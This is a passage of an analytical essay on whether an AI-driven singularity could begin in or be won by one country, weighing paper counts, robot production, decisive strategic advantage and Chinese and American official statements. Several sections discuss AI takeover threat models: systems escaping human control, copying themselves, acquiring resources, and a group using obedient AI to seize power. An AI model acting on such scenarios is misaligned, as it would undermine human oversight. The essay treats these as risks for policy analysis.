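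The Strategist attributes China's rise to its government's investment decisions years ago, billions in additional spending since, and too little spending elsewhere, including recent American cuts. Research that depends on a state budget can grow only about as fast as the budget. For research to drive its own growth, its results would have to increase the capacity to do more research, and nobody can tell from a count of papers whether they do.

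Paper counts are also an uncertain guide to who has the better technology. In ASPI's latest figures, Iran is ahead of the United States in smart materials and biofuels, which probably reflects what Iranian universities publish more than the state of the two countries' industries. The United States narrowly led natural language processing, the field that language models come from, until the 2026 update. Kania (2017) wrote in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that China had been publishing more than the United States on deep learning since 2014, but judged that it lagged behind in cutting-edge research and development.

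Other indicators produce different rankings. Kania cites 2017 LinkedIn data showing 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, though LinkedIn may well have missed many people in China. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, which covers 25 countries and five technologies, lets readers change the inputs with sliders. That seems sensible, since there is no single correct way to weigh chips against papers or patents.

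It is also hard to say which country a piece of research belongs to. According to Gaida and colleagues, researchers with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote a fifth of China's high-impact papers. The results also cross borders, because a highly cited paper is one that many other researchers have already used, some of them abroad.

People also compare countries by lag, the time it takes one country to match what another could already do. Lag is a more direct measure of what the technology can do than a count of papers, but it can't reveal a runaway either. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does six months later. If capability doubles every ten years, the leader is always 3.5% ahead. If capability instead follows the hyperbolic curve 20/(20 − t), with t in years, the leader starts 2.5% ahead, is 50% ahead a year before the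 curve becomes infinite, and has 27 times the follower's capability a week before. In both cases, the lag is always six months. Detecting a runaway requires comparing a country with its own past, but ranks, shares and lags compare it with other countries.

### The "singularity" on the battlefield

The title of Kania's report refers to an idea in Chinese military writing, which she traces to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected AI to speed up combat until it reached a "singularity" (奇点), at which human brains could no longer cope with the changing situation and people would have to leave most decisions to machines. The title could easily be misread as saying that China is approaching the technological singularity.

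That spring, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kania reports that the match led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military, where leading strategists thought it showed that AI could take part in command decisions. In Chen's account, machines would do most of the fighting. People would remain planners, administrators and commanders who supervise the machines and keep final authority but don't take part in each decision.

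In Chen's singularity, as in Vinge's, people can't keep up with machines. But Chen's doesn't require greater than human intelligence, because a machine that is only faster than people at a few military decisions could be enough. Kania says that by "AI" she generally means narrow AI, which does particular tasks. She notes that air defence and ship-borne missile defence are highly automated, so small parts of warfare may already be close to Chen's threshold.

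A battlefield has at least two sides, so one country can't undergo this singularity alone. The idea isn't uniquely Chinese. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre compares it with what two Americans, retired general John Allen and entrepreneur Amir Husain, call "hyperwar". Scharre thinks war beyond human control is unlikely in the near or even medium term. If it happened, people might still choose whether to start a war but be unable to stop it from escalating.

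Kania attributed the idea only to "certain" thinkers in the Chinese military, which did not seem to have a formal AI strategy at the time. She saw reasons commanders might adopt it and reasons they might resist. They are used to keeping decisions at the top, so they might like a machine that lets them bypass their subordinates, or they might be unwilling to hand over any control. More recently, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, discussed what general AI would mean for war.

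Chen's scenario involves a kind of feedback, because each side has to decide faster when the other does. But faster decisions in combat don't by themselves produce more capable machines, so this is not the feedback Good described.

### Could a runaway begin in one country?

The newsletter's title is easier to defend than the essay, because it says only that the singularity will *begin* in China. One country can't possess a worldwide change in human affairs, but such a change can start in one country. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and other countries went through it later. An intelligence explosion would likewise start with specific machines in one building.

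For AI software, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests a test of the returns that Chalmers and Yudkowsky asked about. The test is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, the same chips could do at least twice as much research, and the feedback would sustain itself until it met some other limit. Estimates from past research leave it uncertain whether the improvement would reach a doubling, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that it would exceed one.

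This test does not depend on nationality. If the returns are high enough, they are probably high enough for both American and Chinese companies, which can read much of the same research. The country matters because the leading developer and its chips are located there.

On this basis, the 2026 evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, an American company, is direct evidence about feedback, unlike a count of papers. But METR assessed only Anthropic in that report, so the estimate doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up research at Chinese companies.

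### Robots that build robots

China has a better claim in manufacturing. The three feedback loops that Forethought distinguished all produce more capable AI. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots expand the physical economy that produces them. They divide it into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally factories build things with atomic precision.

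Davidson and MacAskill think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that copying a factory doesn't require a new idea. A second factory built to the same design should work about as well as the first, whereas software gets better only if a person or machine finds a new way to improve it.

If a group of robots takes a year to build a second group of the same size, along with the factory and all the parts, the number of robots doubles every year. That is only exponential growth. The doubling time would shrink if, for example, each generation worked faster or designed a better factory. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and how natural resources might limit the growth.

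They also ask whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still become dominant in industry, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage. This is a much better version of the newsletter's argument, because how fast a country can build directly affects how fast the loop runs.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new factory usually takes ten to twelve months in China, and can take as little as six to nine, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. If construction time were the only limit on how fast robot numbers doubled, and they doubled every nine months in China and every 24 months elsewhere, then in six years they would grow 256-fold in China and 8-fold elsewhere.

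That comparison probably exaggerates China's advantage. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months, so they might keep up until they ran out of plants. The report's main example of fast construction is in China but belongs to an American company. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

None of this shows that the loop is already running. Denain and Rivière estimate the world's output of several kinds of robot as follows.

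| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms already help build other robots, but their production is growing the slowest, at about 9% a year. Production of humanoids is growing the fastest, but from a tiny base, and customers buy most of them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Buyers' spending, rather than the robots' own work, therefore drives this growth. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese manufacturers sell them for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Despite this lead, selling more four-legged robots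 doesn't speed up production of the next ones, because they mostly do inspection and security work.

A shortage of one part can also hold up the whole loop. Most of a humanoid's major joints need a reducer, a precision gear that turns a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. The world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as are made now. Robots that could assemble other robots but not make reducers would soon run out of them. Chinese firms are well placed to expand the supply because suppliers, assemblers and customers are close together.

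Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots, because they expect this to matter only once many capable robots are at work. They assume that people keep running the factories. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This would be a huge industry, but its growth would not be self-sustaining.

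### What a national claim would have to show

Someone who says that a country is entering runaway growth should first name what is growing, such as its number of robots or the research ability of its AI systems, and then show that the doubling time is getting shorter because the robots or AI systems are themselves speeding up the growth. If it is getting shorter because of a larger state budget or a rush of new buyers, the growth could stop when that spending ends.

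They also need to show that the important parts of the loop are inside the country. A country that imports its chips or reducers can grow only as fast as its suppliers allow. If other countries can download its AI models or copy its factories, the growth will soon spread beyond the country where it began. The growth would also have to be driven by greater-than-human intelligence to be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

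For robots, the most useful evidence would be the share of the work that robots do in the factories that make robots and their parts. As with AI research, even if robots did 80% of that work, the people who do the rest would still limit output.

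## The claim that the first country to get there wins

The first country to set off a loop like this might gain no lasting advantage, because others could set off their own a few months later. Some people think a lead of a few months would be decisive. Their arguments are mostly about AGI or superintelligence rather than a "singularity", and they rely on an idea from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

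Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage and never use it. Bostrom was asking mainly about machines and the projects that build them. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on Bostrom's chapter, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its rivals and establish a singleton, a single power that nobody can challenge. Later writers applied the idea to countries.

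### A strong claim and a weaker one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of this claim in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. With weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very rapid. He adds that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the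 rival used them.

Anthropic bases its argument on "transformative AI", which it expects to arrive by 2028. In *2028* (2026), its paper on competition between the United States and China, it estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying what American models can do. Anthropic says such a lead would be "enormously advantageous", but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest that also depends on how well each country adopts AI, sells it abroad and stays politically stable.

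So only Aschenbrenner claims that the first country wins outright. Anthropic's claim that being ahead would be very valuable is much easier to believe.

### What a four-month lead could turn into

The best argument for the strong claim is based on how faster progress affects a lead. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months in two countries, and one country is four months behind. The leader's AI is then twice as capable as the follower's.

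Suppose the leader's AI gets good enough to speed up AI research tenfold, so that capability doubles every 12 days. The follower's AI reaches the same level four months later and gets the same speed-up. By then the leader's AI has doubled in capability ten times and is about 1,000 times as capable as the follower's. If capability is measured, as METR does, by how long the tasks an AI can do would take a person, the follower's AI might manage three-hour tasks while the leader's managed tasks that take a year and a half.

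The follower is still only four months behind. The gap has widened because the leader now does much more in four months, and it stays at 1,000 as long as both keep growing at the new rate. If the leader's progress levels off, the follower reaches the same level four months later and the gap disappears. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or use it to get something it could keep.

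Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, measured a leader's advantage in years of progress at the historical pace. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten every ship of the old type combined. If technology advanced 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would equal those 30 years of progress; at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage under those conditions.

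| How much technology speeds up | What a four-month lead is worth | What a two-year lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | 33 years | 200 years |

Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of technological progress in less than a decade is a speed-up of a little over ten times. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would match the technological lead in the Gulf War, but a lead of four months would equal only about three and a half years of progress at the normal rate. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not come to dominate the world. A lead of a few months therefore seems decisive only if technology speeds up far more than tenfold, or if the AI itself is a powerful enough weapon.

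All of this assumes the speed-up without showing that it will happen. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's case for a very fast takeoff is similarly circular, because it is plausible only to someone who already expects one. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence of a speed-up, but it belongs in the first row of the table, and it concerns AI research rather than weapons.

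### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also win without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI and robots supply the labour, so that an economy can turn its output into more workers. Growth may then become hyperbolic, and under the hyperbolic law a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought imagines countries that don't trade or share technology and that all follow the formula

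Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is the same for all of them. The table applies this to a world divided 60 to 40, with k chosen so that the larger economy starts by growing 6% a year and the smaller one 4%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
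| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the shares would have stayed at 60% and 40%.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they traded with each other, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can win this way. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output.

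The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so a bloc could try to outgrow the rest of the world sooner than any one country could. But its members might not trust each other, because some of them could later do the same to the others. If 51 people out of 100 joined up and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do it again. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop its country from splitting up.

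Forethought also suggests that a country could keep its advantage after growth levels off by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy in the solar system, other countries could never match its resources, even if they caught up in technology.

Forethought describes all this as speculative, and its author is quite unsure whether one country would succeed. The main doubt is about copying, which is also a problem for the four-month calculation.

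### Would the lead survive copying?

A country wins by being first only if four things are true: its lead lasts even if rivals copy its work, better AI turns into power before rivals can respond, the government controls the company that builds the AI, and somebody controls the AI itself. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that his own argument was wrong about copying because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the projects are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens in the four-month calculation. But suppose that nine tenths of the leader's new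 ideas come from public research. That research speeds up both projects, and the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically because the follower gets through the missing ideas much faster. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

A follower also gains if it can use the leader's AI for its own research, because it doesn't have to build an equally good AI first. The table repeats the four-month calculation with different delays before the follower speeds up.

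| When the follower speeds up tenfold | Leader's advantage afterwards | Follower's lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months after the leader | 1,000 times | 4 months |
| 2 months after | 45 times | 2.2 months |
| 1 month after | 9.5 times | 1.3 months |
| At the same time | 2 times | 12 days |

According to Anthropic, Chinese companies already open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models, train their own models on these answers, and use American models as research tools. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and that someone could explain the most important ones in an hour-long phone call. Both were arguing for better protection, but their evidence is also a reason to doubt that the American lead will last.

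Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts in his *2025 letter* that there will be a decisive advantage. He expects that if American companies build a superintelligence, Chinese companies will probably follow closely. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he sees no reason to think the United States could keep a monopoly, since it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, who quotes the letter in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. His comparison suggests that a short lead matters most to countries that are already fighting for survival.

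The best reply to the point about copying is that a country that steals a model still needs data centres to run it. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. With that gap, China could run about an eleventh as many copies of a stolen American model as the United States could.

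Aschenbrenner was less confident about chips. He thought China could make good enough chips with older methods, and that electricity would be scarcer. In ten years, China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Even without theft, ordinary business would spread the technology. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems instructing German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. American companies would compete to sell this service, and the robots would be in Germany. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere, even if the United States has a big lead. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.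 Its government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a while.

Kokotajlo mentions that Britain had laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got the plans out anyway. He thinks a single AI project would leak less than an entire economy. That seems right for AI training methods, but much less so for robots, which a buyer can take apart.

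### From better AI to more power

Anthropic says a government can put a new military capability to use "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten technologies that, like electricity, eventually affected most of the economy, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than impressive new weapons. Ding adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of how quickly both sides in the Ukraine war develop equipment.

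Ding also describes an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganize their jobs around supervising it. He asks readers to imagine an entire army or economy making the same adjustments.

Anthropic fears that if Chinese models came close to American ones, China might overtake the United States by adopting AI faster. Ding replies that China has usually been slow to adopt new technology widely. For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although Chinese companies such as Alibaba are strong cloud providers.

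A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI will improve massively in a short time. This criticism is fair. The need to reorganize factories slowed the adoption of earlier technologies such as the electric motor. A sufficiently advanced AI system could plan much of the reorganization itself, so its adoption might take years rather than decades.

Winning with a lead of only months would be much harder. Building a new factory usually takes at least six months even in China, so a country with a four-month lead couldn't finish one to make the weapons its AI had designed. It would have to win with software or with what existing factories could make. Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of months relies largely on these, including hacking that shuts down the rival's military, small swarms of drones and new biological weapons.

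Hacking is the most plausible of these, because a program can act as soon as it exists. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox web browser, with help from its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ding takes this as a sign that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. But these defenders benefited because Anthropic gave them access to the model, and a government that wanted to attack a rival would not share its model with that rival.

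A nuclear-armed rival is a harder case than Iraq. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but about three missiles got through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. To win without heavy losses, the leading country would have to stop nearly all of its rival's warheads and be sure beforehand that it could.

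In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army, industry and territory to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle what would have happened, and reasonable people disagree about whether even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon was decisive.

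Rivals might also act before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible, and Aschenbrenner expects them to have strong incentives to disable its data centres. The more firmly other governments believe that the first country wins everything, the stronger their reason to attack early or sabotage the leader. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer them a deal once it is clearly going to win, promising not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. They would have to trust a country that could soon break its promises without fear of punishment.

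Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, thinks the picture of a single race is misleading. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China aren't following the same path to leadership in AI. Earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguished at least five races, including races to develop the best AI, to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. This is close to Anthropic's list of fronts. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about whether a large enough lead in developing the best AI would decide all the other races.

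### The company and its government

The leading developers in the United States are private companies, whose interests can conflict with keeping an American lead. A company wants to sell its AI to foreign customers, even though this helps those customers catch up.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which is roughly what Forethought expects just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion in that time. Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a company could outgrow the world, and has since become somewhat more open to very fast doubling.

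Governments would probably step in long before that. In the reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's. If he is right, the government would get control in the end, but it would first have to notice what was happening and might then have to act quickly.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take over the leading AI projects. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates have done better on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security, but policy has moved toward commercial deals and looser export controls.

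China may have the same problem. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes that this claim has some merit, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government. But the rules don't make clear who has to report or how serious a flaw has to be, and the ministry in charge may not be able to handle all the reports.

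AI companies also benefit when the government thinks of AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* interprets such talk partly as an attempt to avoid unwanted regulation. This incentive is a good reason to check what the companies say, but it doesn't show that their claims are false.

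It is also unclear who would count as "the country", because its victory could leave most of its people worse off. Forethought's most worrying example is a small group that uses obedient AI systems to seize power in the leading country and then sets out to outgrow the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. He is writing about authoritarian governments, but the robots would equally protect anyone who controlled them in a democracy.

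### Would anyone control the machine?

The claim also assumes that a superintelligence would do what the winner wanted. Vinge thought that nobody could use such a machine as a tool, and Good seems to have decided late in life that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Kokotajlo was interested in a decisive advantage partly because an AI system that its makers had failed to control might get one, and a human group taking over the world was not his main worry.

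Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives a country time to pause. He thinks developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems are safe. A country that is two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, while a country that is two months ahead would fall four months behind. Anthropic likewise argues that closely matched companies will feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly.

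Aschenbrenner's safety plan works only if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead. A government that believes a few months could decide the future of the world will find that very hard, so his strong claim makes the plan less likely to succeed. Anthropic's weaker claim fits the plan better.

Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He cites a mathematical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which additional competitors made the outcome better or worse depending on how capable they were. He also thinks that stricter controls on chips would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

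Other critics think the belief in a race is the greater danger. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. *Against Aschenbrenner* says that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could do far more harm than the threat it is meant to counter. These arguments don't show that a decisive advantage is impossible, but if one is possible, both countries have a reason to make sure that neither has to rush for it.

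It would hardly matter which country built a superintelligence if people failed to control it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control, and OpenAI lost track of much weaker systems during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Can anyone predict who wins a singularity?

The claim that a country will win "the singularity" also conflicts with the strong version of Vinge's idea, which holds that nobody can predict anything about what comes afterwards. That includes which country would benefit and whether countries would still exist. On this version, one could try to predict who will get there first, but not that getting there first will be an advantage.

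Predicting a winner isn't self-contradictory if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument doesn't imply that the results are impossible to foresee. The four-month calculation and Forethought's growth model are both predictions about an explosion of some kind, though they could easily be wrong. Vinge's milder claim, that later progress will be harder to understand than earlier progress, is also compatible with a rough forecast of who will be more powerful.

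People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Deep Blue's opponents could predict that it would win without predicting its moves, because they knew its programmers had built it to win. Predicting in the same way that a superintelligence will make a country win requires knowing that the system's goal is that country's success.

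## How the US and Chinese governments use the words

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump suggested renaming AI "super intelligence", or SI, at the United Nations General Assembly. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says his reason was that the word "artificial" can make something sound unreal. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new name in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order gave regulators 60 days to define the term legally, and that the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies the same day.

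The government therefore adopted the term before deciding what it meant. Trump uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than the best people. When Meta's head of AI warned that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he wasn't using the word in Trump's sense.

Whether Trump's claims about American leadership are true depends on what he means by superintelligence. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports him saying in November that the United States leads the world in superintelligence and that Americans have just invented it. If he means AI, the first claim is reasonable, since American models are ahead, but the second is wrong, since researchers have been building AI since the 1950s. If he means what researchers mean,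 nobody is known to have a superintelligence. The legal definition is ambiguous in the same way, so a law about "super intelligence" could apply to all AI, including spam filters, or to no existing system.

Trump was claiming a lead before he changed the vocabulary, posting on 14 September that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). During a visit to Ireland that month, he said that whoever wins AI wins, as Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l’IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l’attention des méfaits* reports in French. That sounds like Aschenbrenner's claim about arriving first, but Trump didn't explain what winning would mean.

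### One set of talks with two names

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence". The ministry politely acknowledged the term without using it, although Chinese has a standard equivalent, 超级智能. A Fudan University report for the World AI Conference in July uses the Chinese term in its title, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and discusses risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. Beijing may have wanted to avoid endorsing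 an American slogan, or it may have kept "AI" because all its own policies use that name.

### Human control and national rivalry in Chinese statements

Xi's speech at the same conference described AI as a danger to everyone and also made a case for China. In the passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint interprets as a criticism of American limits on chip exports. *Kimi and Xi*, also from ChinaTalk, suggests that much of the speech was aimed at developing countries, which China hopes to attract with open models and cooperation.

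China's internet regulator had been more specific about the danger in its 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework, which says that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. This is close to what Vinge feared, but the quoted passage doesn't give a cause for the leaps, which wouldn't necessarily come from a feedback loop. The 2026 update adds that AI is getting better at acting on people's behalf, dealing with the physical world and deceiving people.

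The regulator published the update on 14 September. That same day, Trump posted about the US leading China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American proposals to slow AI down "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival. One can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and that a slowdown is the wrong response, but anyone who fears a sudden leap and rejects a slowdown needs another way to prepare for it.

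A day earlier, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published a list of the risks from AI, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it. The list included threats to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise connects China's AI race with the need to preserve the Party's control. An AI system that faithfully served a group of dissidents would be under human control but not Party control, and Chen would still count it as a threat.

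### What *Qiushi* meant by 智能爆发

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published a stronger warning that in a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"), AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of the Chinese debate, uses this translation but notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean the looser "intelligence burst".

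The first two characters mean intelligence, and the dispute is about the last two. 爆发 means to break out or erupt, and Chinese speakers use it of volcanoes, wars and epidemics. The usual translation of Good's term is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. A writer who wanted to refer unmistakably to Good would probably have chosen that. But "explosion" is also a normal translation of 爆发, as in 寒武纪大爆发, the Cambrian explosion. That example also shows that the word needn't imply a runaway process in which each generation designs the next.

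The choice affects whether the journal accepted Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. It matters less for the warning, because AI systems with goals of their own could threaten people even if human engineers had produced the burst of progress.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That is significant, but there are good reasons not to treat it as a policy change. jacquesthibs points out that it doesn't call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view. The regulator had also made much the same point a year earlier, so the main difference is the outlet's prestige.

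In May, *Qiushi* had published a very different article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), on the frontier of AI and the state of competition. Yu, who heads a state research institute, cited Xi's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for China. The journal can publish both articles because the Party holds the positions in each.

Other official sources kept to the older position. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which is roughly the danger *Qiushi* described. After an American newspaper predicted that China would soon panic about AI, the state-run Global Times replied in *The real reason why US media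 is freaking out over China’s AI* that the country was developing AI quickly and safely.

If the warning in *Qiushi* was meant to prepare for a new policy, one would expect rules that companies must follow, such as limits on letting AI systems train their successors. Even without such rules, the warning is good evidence that the Party allows people to discuss the danger openly.

### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

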